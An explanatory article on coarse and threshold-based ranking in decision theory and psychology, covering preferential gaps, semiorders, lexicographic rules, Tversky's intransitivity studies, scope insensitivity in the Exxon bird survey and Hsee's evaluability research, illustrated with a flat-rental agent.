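# Coarse attribute-based ranking and insensitivity to small improvements in AI decision systems

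## What does it mean to rank options coarsely?

A coarse ranking uses less information about the options than is available. Hotel star ratings, for example, treat two four-star hotels as equals even if one has quieter rooms, and a hotel that buys better mattresses usually keeps the same rating. Coarse rankings are easy to produce and read, but an option can improve slightly without ranking any higher. Decision theorists, the philosophers and economists who study rational choice, have discussed agents that don't respond to small improvements since the 1950s. The topic now also matters in practice because software agents have begun to make choices for people.

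Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a flat to rent, and cares only about price and location. The agent scores each flat from 0 to 10 on both, with a higher price score meaning a lower rent. Flat A scores 8 for price and 4 for location, while flat B scores 4 for price and 8 for location. The landlord of A then lowers the rent slightly. At the new rent, the flat, now labelled A+, scores 8.2 for price and still 4 for location. If the agent had no preference between A and B, the user might expect it to prefer A+ to B because of the lower rent. Whether it does depends on how it ranks the flats.

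### The basic terms

The flats are the options, and price and location are their attributes, the features on which the agent scores them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) illustrates the same set-up with a gardener who compares vegetables by taste, number of meals and price. According to the paper, typical methods then turn each option's scores into a single number and rank the options by it. With equal weights on price and location, that number is the average, so A and B each get 6 and A+ gets 6.1.

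*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how the planning software of self-driving cars rates candidate paths by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios. In Wang's holiday example, an agent choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona could likewise score Lisbon's lower cost and Barcelona's architecture, weight the scores, add them up and return the city with the higher total.

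The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, so "the agent prefers B" is a different claim from "B is better". Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, a proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown, says that an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. This definition is useful for software because it assumes nothing about an inner life. An agent that would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y lacks a preference between them.

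Indifference is one way of lacking a preference. An indifferent agent values two options exactly equally, so any improvement to one settles the choice. In Thornley's example, two identical envelopes each contain three dollar bills. A person who is indifferent between them will want the first envelope if a dollar is added to it, and the second if a dollar is removed from the first.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An agent that ranks flats by their exact averages meets both requirements automatically, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. Transitivity also implies that if an agent is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, it must prefer A+ to B. A+ is at least as good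 as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. If A+ and B were equally good, A would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+ over A.

One option dominates another when it is better in some respect and worse in none. A+ dominates A, but neither dominates B or is dominated by it, because price and location favor different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats a comparison like A+ against A as free of conflict, so the overall preference can simply follow the attributes. When attributes conflict, according to the entry, no simple method is plausible in every application, and adding up scores is one of five common methods.

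Some programs use only dominance to narrow the options. Pareto optimisation, as Wang describes it, discards every option that another dominates and returns the rest. Of the three flats, it would discard A and return A+ and B. Wang gives the real-world example of a simulation study of liver transplants in the United States, which compared hundreds of policies for sharing donor organs across regions. The researchers marked the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

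### Four ways for a lower rent to count for nothing

An agent that compares exact averages will take A+ over B, 6.1 against 6. It is easy to build one that does not.

The agent might round each average to a whole number, so that 6.1 becomes 6 and all three flats tie. This is a graded ranking, which sorts options into bands and treats all options in a band as tied. Grading can also happen earlier, at the level of a single attribute. Cailloux and Destercke's gardener, for example, rates taste on a scale of four letters, so a slightly sweeter carrot may well keep its letter. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor that registers sugar in steps of ten grains. The sensor reads 0 for zero to nine grains and 1 for ten to nineteen, so nine added grains can leave the reading unchanged, but a tenth changes it. Likewise, if flat A's price score had risen from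 8.9 to 9.1, the same 0.2 gain would have lifted its average from 6.45 to 6.55 and its grade from 6 to 7.

The agent might instead keep the exact averages and disregard small gaps between them. Under a threshold rule, it prefers one option to another only if the gap exceeds a fixed amount. With a threshold of 0.5, A+'s advantage of 0.1 is too small. Thresholds and grades can give different results. Flats worth 6.45 and 6.55 fall into different grades, but the threshold agent prefers neither because the gap is too small. Flats worth 5.5 and 6.4 share a grade, but the threshold agent prefers the second.

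A cruder design scores location alone. It ignores rent, so the agent ranks A+ and A equally. B ranks above both because its location scores 8 and theirs scores 4, and it would rank above A even if A were rent-free.

In the remaining case, the agent considers both scores for every flat, prefers A+ to A, and still has no preference between A+ and B. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. An example is the choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. At some pair of salaries, most people would probably have no preference, and modestly raising one salary would not give them one. Completeness rules out such gaps. Many philosophers hold that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The small-improvement argument for that view starts from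 cases like this. Many authors say "incommensurable" instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some use the two words interchangeably while others give them distinct meanings.

### Where the information goes

A simple way to tell the four agents apart is to remove B and have each choose between A and A+. These are the same flat at two rents, so the choice should be trivial.

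| How the agent ranks | A+ against A | A+ against B | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number grades | Tie | Tie | None of the two |
| Threshold of 0.5 | No preference | No preference | Transitivity |
| Location alone | Tie | Prefers B | None of the two |
| All scores, with a preferential gap | Prefers A+ | No preference | Completeness |

Only the agent with the gap reliably takes the cheaper lease. The other three may pay more for the same rooms, because A+'s lower rent improves the flat without raising it in their rankings. The rounding agent works out the average and then rounds the difference away. The threshold agent records the 6.1 but doesn't use it, and the location agent never collects the rent. A designer could make these rankings reflect the lower rent by using finer grades, a smaller threshold or a second attribute, respectively.

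Two of the most wasteful rules still pass both tests in the last column because each ranks options by a single number, either a rounded average or a location score, and any such ranking is complete and transitive. The threshold rule fails because small gaps add up. Given flats worth 6, 6.4 and 6.8, it yields no preference between the first and second or between the second and third, but it yields a preference for the third over the first.

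The agent with the gap may lack a preference for reasons other than rounded scores, and finer scores would not obviously help it. For example, it may not know how much the user cares about rent. If *w* is the weight on price and 1 − *w* is the weight on location, then A is worth 4 + 4*w*, A+ is worth 4 + 4.2*w*, and B is worth 8 − 4*w*. A+ beats A at every weight above zero. It beats B only if *w* is greater than about 0.488, so the lower rent moves the threshold only slightly from the 0.5 that A needed. An agent that knows only that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can therefore be certain that A+ ranks above A, but it cannot rank A+ against B. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods of this type, which count one option as "necessarily preferred" to another only when every model of the user that fits the known facts ranks it higher.

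Alternatively, the user may have thought hard about rent and location and still have no exact weight, meaning no rate at which they would trade one for the other. Cailloux and Destercke describe the contrast as absence of knowledge versus knowledge of absence, and regard both readings as legitimate in different settings. The difference affects what an agent should do next. A few more questions should uncover a definite weight if the user has one. If not, more questions will not find one, and answers given under pressure may be a product of the questioning itself.

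The gap can also come from discarding information. A program that compares options by dominance alone ranks A+ above A but does not rank A+ against B. This matches the pattern in the table, but only because the program ignores the size of every difference. It would also fail to rank a flat scoring 8 and 4 against one scoring 1 and 4.1, where almost any user would take the first. Wang makes the same objection with a more extreme pair, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, yet nobody finds the choice hard. So a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement is compatible with full use of the information, but does not prove it.

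### Irrational, or just a bad chooser?

Much of the debate about whether agents like these are irrational concerns money pumps, which are series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it worse off than at the start. Gustafsson (2022) uses them in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rationality requires completeness and transitivity. In the flat example, an agent that holds A+ might swap it for B, since it has no preference between them, and then swap B for A for the same reason. It would then have the flat it started with at a higher rent.

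The other question is whether the user ends up in a worse flat than a more detailed ranking would have found. The answers to the two questions can differ. The location agent has an orderly ranking, but it will send a user who cares about rent to B however cheap A becomes. The agent with the gap violates completeness, but picking one at random does no harm if the user also has no preference between A+ and B. The grading agent loses at most 0.1 of a point on these three flats, which the user may never notice, but it could lose almost a full point on other flats in the same grade.

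## Which choice rules make an agent ignore small differences?

Economists and psychologists developed most of the rules below as models of human choice. Each takes only a few lines of code, and they differ in which improvements they make an agent ignore.

### A threshold on overall value

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gave the threshold rule its standard form. Each option x has a utility u(x), a number for how much the agent values it, and the agent prefers x to y only if u(x) is greater than u(y) + t, where t is the fixed threshold. Economists more often assume that people rank options without a threshold. *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (Jamison and Lau, 1973) points out that people would need to tell options apart almost perfectly to do this.

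Luce imagines someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next and has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

Suppose an agent prefers one option to another only when its overall utility is more than 1 higher. If three options have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the agent has a preference only between the first and the last, so "no noticeable difference" is not transitive. Preference is still transitive, because if x's utility is more than 1 above y's, and y's is more than 1 above z's, then x's is more than 2 above z's. An agent with a single threshold on overall utility therefore never prefers x to y, y to z and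 z to x.

The rule also appears in current machine learning. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes software that infers a person's utilities from pairwise comparisons. One of the tutorial's nine models includes a just noticeable difference. Without such a threshold, a program that treated every tie as exact equality would infer from the coffee drinker's answers about neighboring cups that all 401 cups were equally good.

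Luce called the resulting pattern of preferences a semiorder. In a semiorder, an agent that prefers w to x and y to z must also prefer w to z or y to x, because whichever of w and y has the higher utility exceeds both x and z by more than t. An agent's choices alone can therefore show that it isn't using a threshold. For example, let B+ be flat B in a slightly better location. An agent with a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement, can prefer A+ to A and B+ to B while having no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. No single threshold on overall value produces that combination.

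### Bands and ranks

Graded rankings keep ties transitive, but a small difference can still decide the choice when it crosses the edge of a band. If an agent sorts scores out of 100 into bands of ten, it treats 70 and 79 as tied despite the nine-point gap, but ranks 70 above 69.

When a band covers ten whole-number scores, a one-point improvement moves an option into the next band only if it already has the highest score in its band. That option is treated as if it had gained ten points, while options at the other nine scores gain nothing. If scores are spread evenly, the average gain is still about one point, but a landlord who lowers the rent enough to improve its score by one point has a nine in ten chance of seeing no effect.

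Bands also discard more information than a threshold of similar size. Under bands of ten, a flat that improves from 71 to 78 does no better against any rival. Under a threshold of ten, the agent still doesn't prefer the improved flat to the old version, but it now prefers the flat to a rival worth 65, because the lead has grown from 6 to 13. An observer who saw enough choices could therefore work out that 78 is better than 71 if the agent used a threshold, but not if it used bands.

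Ranking the options on each attribute has a similar effect, because a rank doesn't record the size of a lead. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study a rule that credits an option only for the attributes on which it ranks first. The chooser attends to each attribute with some probability and may choose nothing. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for price and 0.9 for location, and that flat A ranks first on price and flat B on location. A is chosen with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.9), or 6%, and B with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.6), or 36%. The chooser picks neither the remaining 58% of the time. Lowering A's rent changes none of these figures, because A was already the cheaper flat. If the list also included a flat with a price score of 8.1, the same rent cut would matter, because it would move A from second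 place on price to first.

### Rules that stop early

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described satisficing, a procedure in which an agent sets a minimum for each attribute, inspects options in the order it finds them, and takes the first that meets every minimum. The agent doesn't rank the options. Simon reasoned that real choosers rarely look for the best option because searching and calculating take time and effort.

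Suppose the minimums are 7 for price and 4 for location. Both A and A+ pass, so the agent takes whichever it finds first, and the lower rent of A+ doesn't affect the choice. If the agent finds A first, it never learns that A+ is further down the list. A rent cut helps only if it raises a flat's price score past the minimum, for example from 6.9 to 7.1. In effect, the agent sorts flats into two grades, acceptable and unacceptable, and breaks ties by order of appearance.

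Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, discards options in stages. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a price score of at least 8. At each stage, the agent picks an aspect at random, with a higher chance for more important ones, and drops every option that lacks it. It stops when one option remains.

Under elimination by aspects, a small improvement affects the agent's choices only if it adds an aspect. Suppose A has low rent, B has a good location, and each aspect has a weight of 50. The agent chooses A and B equally often. A+ is the same as A but with slightly lower rent. If the two rents fall in the same category, the agent sees no difference between A+ and A. But if A+'s rent is also below some round figure, and this counts as an extra aspect with a weight of 1, the agent always chooses A+ over A, because they differ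 only in that aspect. It chooses A+ over B 51 times in 101, or about 50.5% of the time. By Thornley's definition, on which a preference is a reliable choice, the agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B, so elimination by aspects can produce a preferential gap.

Take-the-best, a rule that the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in the 1990s, is for judging which of two things has more of some quantity that the agent cannot look up. In their best-known example, the agent judges which of two cities has more inhabitants. It goes through yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city is the national capital, starting with the cue that has been right most often. It stops at the first cue on which the cities differ and picks the city whose answer suggests a larger population. If no cue separates them, it guesses. Improvements on cues after the deciding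 one have no effect, however large they are. Whether ignoring them makes the judgement less accurate depends on the setting.

A lexicographic rule applies the same idea to full scores. The agent compares options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) gives the example of two Samsung phones. The Galaxy A51 cost $479.99 in Canada and had 64 GB of storage, while the A71 cost $599.99 and had 128 GB. A buyer who puts price first takes the A51, and will still take it if the price of the A71 falls slightly.

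But the same buyer would choose the A51 even if the A71 cost $480.00, giving up half the storage to save one cent. A lexicographic rule is extremely sensitive to small differences on the top attribute and ignores even large differences on the others unless there is a tie. Goswami and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable mainly when options differ marginally. They think the rule can be useful when the products on sale differ substantially on every attribute, as phones often do.

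### A threshold on the most important attribute

One remedy for the one-cent problem is to ignore small differences on the most important attribute and decide by the next one. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. He describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the higher scorer. Otherwise, the employer chooses the more experienced applicant.

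This rule can produce a cycle. Suppose three applicants have (intelligence, experience) scores of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the threshold on intelligence is 1.5.

- (1, 3) against (2, 2): the intelligence gap is 1, which is too small to count. Experience decides, and (1, 3) wins.
- (2, 2) against (3, 1): the gap is again 1. Experience decides, and (2, 2) wins.
- (1, 3) against (3, 1): the gap is 2, which exceeds the threshold. Intelligence decides, and (3, 1) wins.

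Each of the three applicants loses to one of the others. Tversky notes that if an employer compares applicants in pairs and keeps the winner each time, the choice depends on the order of the pairs. Here, the applicant who is compared last gets the job. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, suggests instead ranking each option by its average result against the whole group. Each applicant has one win and one loss, so all three tie if only wins and losses count.

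An agent using this rule ignores small gains on its top attribute but can act on equally small gains on a lower-ranked one. Suppose price is the top attribute for the flats, with a threshold of 1. The agent has no preference between A+ and A, because their price scores differ by only 0.2 and their locations are the same. Yet a flat scoring 7.3 for price and 4.1 for location would beat A+. Its price score is 0.9 lower, which is within the threshold, so its slightly higher location score decides the choice.

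Tversky uses a person buying a car to show how this could go wrong outside the laboratory. The basic model costs $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference, so the buyer accepts. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. After several more additions, the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may realize that the extras together are not worth $504.

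Tversky also proved that rules without strict thresholds can produce intransitive choices. Suppose an agent compares two options attribute by attribute, applies some function to each difference, adds up the results, and picks the first option if the total is positive. With three or more attributes, such a rule is guaranteed to be transitive only if every function is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. With two attributes, the two functions must be the same apart from a change of unit.

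An agent choosing between flats might square price differences, keeping their sign, and take location differences at face value. Say three flats score (0, 3), (1, 1.5) and (2, 0) for price and location. Moving from one flat to the next gains 1 on price, which counts as 1, and loses 1.5 on location, so the agent prefers the earlier flat. Moving from the first flat to the last gains 2 on price, which counts as 4, and loses 3 on location, so the agent prefers the last. This is another cycle, although the agent used every score and rounded nothing. It arises because squaring gives small price differences less than proportional weight. A designer can avoid the problem by scoring each option separately and then comparing the totals.

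### Tversky's experiment with gambles

To test whether people ever choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

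Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. A 1/24 difference in chance is hard to see on a disc, but a 25-cent difference in prize is easy to read. Tversky expected some people to ignore the chances when comparing neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference in chances between a and e and choose e.

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who leaned towards this pattern. They came back for five weekly sessions and made each of the ten comparisons 20 times in all. Since people don't always answer the same question the same way, he counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. He then tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which means that a participant who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should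 also choose x over z at least half the time.

Six of the eight participants violated this condition, always in the predicted direction, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another explained afterwards that he chose by the prize when the chances were close and otherwise by the chances. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but wasn't sure.

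Fewer students chose intransitively when the gambles' chances of winning were further apart, as expected if people ignore differences below a threshold. Tversky tested 36 other students in a single session, and 13 met his criterion for intransitivity on the original gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning.

In a further study, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He selected 15 students based on their initial choices, estimated each one's threshold, and built new sets of applicants around it. About 31% of the triples he tested were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%.

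### How often do people really choose in cycles?

Researchers have disputed these results ever since. One worry is that Tversky selected participants who already looked intransitive. He replied that this has no bearing on whether a given person is consistently intransitive. That seems right, but because of the selection, his main experiment can't show how common the pattern is.

A more serious objection is that a person whose preferences are always transitive can appear to choose in a cycle if those preferences change over time. Suppose someone ranks three gambles, from best to worst, as x, y, z on a third of occasions, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. This person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. These frequencies violate weak stochastic transitivity even though every ranking was transitive.

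Any one ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". So even if someone switches between transitive rankings, the three choice rates must add up to between 1 and 2. For the participant with the striking percentages above, the rates for a over c, c over e and e over a were 70%, 60% and 85%, which add up to 2.15. This exceeds the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess.

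*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) describes reanalyses of Tversky's data that reached different conclusions. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found that the data did not require rejecting transitivity if each participant could have a different order. In 2006, Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos concluded from a Bayesian analysis that the data did violate weak stochastic transitivity. The same year, Regenwetter and three co-authors found that the data satisfied the limits of 1 and 2. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking.

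Birnbaum and Gutierrez also collected new data with Tversky's gambles. They presented every choice twice to estimate how often people make mistakes. If someone errs at rate e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so answers that differ 32% of the time imply an error rate of 20%. A person whose preferences really are cyclic should repeat the cycle, while one caused by a mistake should usually disappear the second time.

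Very few people repeated a cycle. When the chances were given as numbers, 5 of 417 students showed the predicted cycle over a, c and e twice, and 1 of 327 did so when the prizes were 100 times as large. More than half of each group ranked the three gambles by the chance of winning both times. This result counted against the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig had proposed in 2006 as a model of how most people choose between gambles. The heuristic is a close relative of the lexicographic semiorder and ignores differences of less than 0.1 in the chance of winning. It mispredicted the majority's choice in seven of the ten comparisons.

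Tversky had shown the chances only as discs, so Birnbaum and Gutierrez tried pie charts too. Of 201 online participants who saw pie charts without numbers, 54 (about 27%) met Tversky's criterion, not far below the rates of roughly a third in some earlier replications. But when Birnbaum and Gutierrez used repeated choices to separate preferences from mistakes, they estimated that only about 6% of this group were truly intransitive. When the charts included numbers, the estimates were between 1% and 2%. Much of the intransitivity in the older studies may therefore have been error, although the 6% was too large to be explained by chance.

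Even the participants who looked intransitive were mostly not following a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum and Gutierrez checked this with two extra choices between a risky gamble that paid $7.25 or $1.25 and a safe one that paid $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had a 5% chance of their larger prize in one choice and a 95% chance in the other. Because the chances are equal within each choice, an agent that compares one attribute at a time should pick the same gamble both times. Most people, including 26 of the 37 students who met Tversky's criterion in that study, instead chose the safe gamble at 5% and the risky one at 95%, as they would if they weighed prizes by their chances. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that similar pie charts looked the same to these students, who then weighed chances and prizes together.

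## What happens when an agent judges by a substitute attribute?

Tversky's students sometimes ignored small differences in the chance of winning, but they knew the chances mattered. A judge can also miss an improvement by unknowingly assessing a different attribute from the one in question. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, called this attribute substitution and used it to explain a range of errors in intuitive judgement.

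### An easy answer to a hard question

When a target attribute is hard to assess, such as how happy someone is with their life, a person may judge a related attribute that comes to mind quickly and give the result as an answer about the target. In a 1988 study, students reported how happy they were in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just counted their dates apparently used the count to judge their happiness.

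Kahneman and Frederick proposed that people judge by a substitute attribute when the target attribute is hard to assess, another is easy to assess, and slower reasoning doesn't catch the switch. They thought people usually check their first impressions only loosely. The two attributes can be of different kinds, because people can match the strength of one to the strength of the other. For example, someone who feels strong pity may express it as a large sum of money.

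Suppose an agent is meant to judge how good each flat is for the user but instead judges how attractive its photos are. A+ has the same photos as A, so its lower rent doesn't raise its rank, but brighter photos would raise A's rank even at the old rent. An improvement affects the ranking only if it changes the substitute attribute. Landlords who knew this would have a reason to improve their photos instead of lowering the rent.

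### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence that people can overlook even very large improvements comes from a survey about birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for harm to nature that most Americans would never see. One way to price such harm is contingent valuation, a type of survey in which people state what they would pay for something no market sells. Exxon hired a team of economists to test how accurate these surveys are.

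For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. The shoppers read about migratory waterfowl that died after landing on waste-oil ponds along the Central Flyway, a migration route. Wire netting over the ponds would save the birds, but oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. One group read that the netting would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Each shopper then stated the most their household would agree to pay per year.

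| Birds saved per year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, as stated to shoppers | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the mean payment rose by a tenth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average payment per bird fell from 4 cents to less than 0.05 cents. Economists call this pattern scope insensitivity. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

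The team found the same pattern with oil spills. Some shoppers read about response centers that would limit the damage from small spills, while others read about centers that would limit the damage from both small and large spills. The second group didn't offer to pay more.

Kahneman and several co-authors later attributed the bird result to substitution. On their account, people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and how strongly they feel about it determines how much they offer. The picture is much the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying.

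### Did the survey cause the result?

Some critics blame the percentages in the questionnaire, since a shopper who cared about the bird population as a whole might reasonably see little difference between "much less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". Desvousges and colleagues included the percentages because people in earlier focus groups had often worked them out for themselves. The objection is fair, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Concern for individual birds did affect the answers, since shoppers who agreed that any waterfowl death is a serious problem tended to offer more in all three groups.

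The test required only that payments rise, not that they rise a hundredfold, so it allows for another objection, that the value of saving birds need not rise in proportion to their number. A household might also offer $25 in every version because that is what it has to spare for wildlife. Its answers would then measure its budget and be weak evidence of how much it values the birds.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson argued that such surveys are unlikely to be insensitive to scope in general, drawing partly on research into how people respond to different descriptions of public policies. He also noted that Exxon sponsored a collection of the critics' research. That calls for caution, since Exxon stood to pay less if courts distrusted the surveys. But Kevin Boyle, a member of the bird team, wrote in 2010 that the company did not pressure the team over what to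 study. In 1993, other economists reported a result similar to the bird team's: they found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. Their study was also part of the Exxon-sponsored collection, so it isn't independent support.

Boyle's own reservation was that each shopper saw only one number of birds, whereas buyers in a market can usually compare options. He cited later research in which people chose between several levels of an environmental good and responded more to scope. This is a good reason to design surveys differently, but it doesn't undermine the finding, because someone who responds to the number of birds only when they can compare it with another isn't responding to the number on its own.

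More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analyzed what people said they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Their baseline result was ambiguous.

The sums themselves may also be unreliable. When Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers to name an amount they would pay for the oil-spill program, 3% named $1,000 or more, but 34% of a separate group said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000. People whose answers depend this much on the form of the question may not have had a settled value for the birds either. The survey is good evidence that the offers barely changed with the number of birds. But nobody measured what the shoppers pictured, so it remains a plausible guess that the image of an oil-soaked bird drove their offers.

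### More dishes for less money

An improvement can even count against an option if it makes the substitute attribute look worse. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces.

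Students who saw only the smaller set would pay $32.69 on average, while those who saw only the larger set would pay $23.25. Students who saw both would pay slightly more for the larger set, $32.03 against $29.70. Hsee called this reversal the less-is-better effect. A student with nothing to compare has little idea whether 31 usable pieces is a lot, but can see immediately that some pieces are broken. Students who saw one set seem to have judged it by the share of intact pieces, 77.5% for the larger set and 100% for the smaller, instead of the number of usable ones. If so, the store could raise the price of the larger set by throwing away its nine broken pieces, although the buyer would gain nothing usable.

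Broken crockery might put buyers off for other reasons. They may suspect that the store handled the whole set roughly, or not want the bother of throwing pieces away. Hsee found the same effect with ice cream, where neither worry applies. Students who saw only one serving would pay $2.26 for 7 ounces in an overfilled 5-ounce cup but only $1.66 for 8 ounces in an underfilled 10-ounce cup. Students who saw both would pay more for the 8 ounces. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes a similar case with baseball cards. People tend to value ten good cards more than ten good cards and three lesser ones when they see each package separately, but not when they see both.

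Hsee conceded that these people did not strictly violate dominance, which would mean preferring a worse option to a better one, because nobody who saw a single set knew about the other. He also argued that separate judgements may predict people's enjoyment better than side-by-side ones, since someone eating from an overfilled cup doesn't usually think about a larger, underfilled one. That argument is weaker for the flats, because a lower rent leaves the tenant with more money every month whether or not they compare flats.

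### Attributes that count only side by side

Hsee (1996) had already proposed an explanation for these reversals in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. An attribute is easy to evaluate if the judge can tell whether a given value is good or bad without a comparison. When a judge sees each option alone, easy attributes have more influence, even if harder ones matter more. Seeing two options side by side makes the harder attributes easier to judge and gives them more influence.

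In one study, 116 students priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered about $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one. The difference between the groups that saw only one might be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal when students saw both was highly significant (p < 0.001). The students cared about the number of entries, but those who saw only one dictionary couldn't tell whether 20,000 was a lot.

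The explanation would be circular if "hard to evaluate" just meant any attribute that people ignore, so Hsee measured evaluability separately in another study. Students priced the services of two programmers, one with better grades and the other with more experience in a made-up programming language. They also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. As predicted, the candidate with better grades earned higher offers when the two were evaluated separately, and the more experienced candidate earned higher offers when they were compared side by side.

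*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a stronger test that changed how easy an attribute was to evaluate. One CD player held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and another held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students were told that less distortion meant better sound. Those who judged only one player offered $212 for the clearer player and $256 for the larger one. Those who saw both offered more for the clearer player, $228 compared with $204.

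Other students also learned that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the clearer player even in separate evaluation, $222 against $177. The players were the same, so the earlier students had ignored distortion because they couldn't interpret the figure. An agent that scores flats one at a time could make the same mistake with A's rent if it didn't know what flats in the area usually cost.

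Evaluability and substitution overlap but differ. A student who relies on a programmer's grades may only be giving too much weight to one attribute that an employer would legitimately consider. Substitution is the stronger claim that the judge answers a different question.

### Substitute, proxy or threshold?

An agent that doesn't respond to a small improvement may be judging the wrong attribute, or judging the right one too coarsely. Hsee and colleagues produced coarse judgements of the right attribute in a study of 294 students. Each student rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a single score in an unfamiliar exam. Some knew nothing about how others had scored, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

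| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

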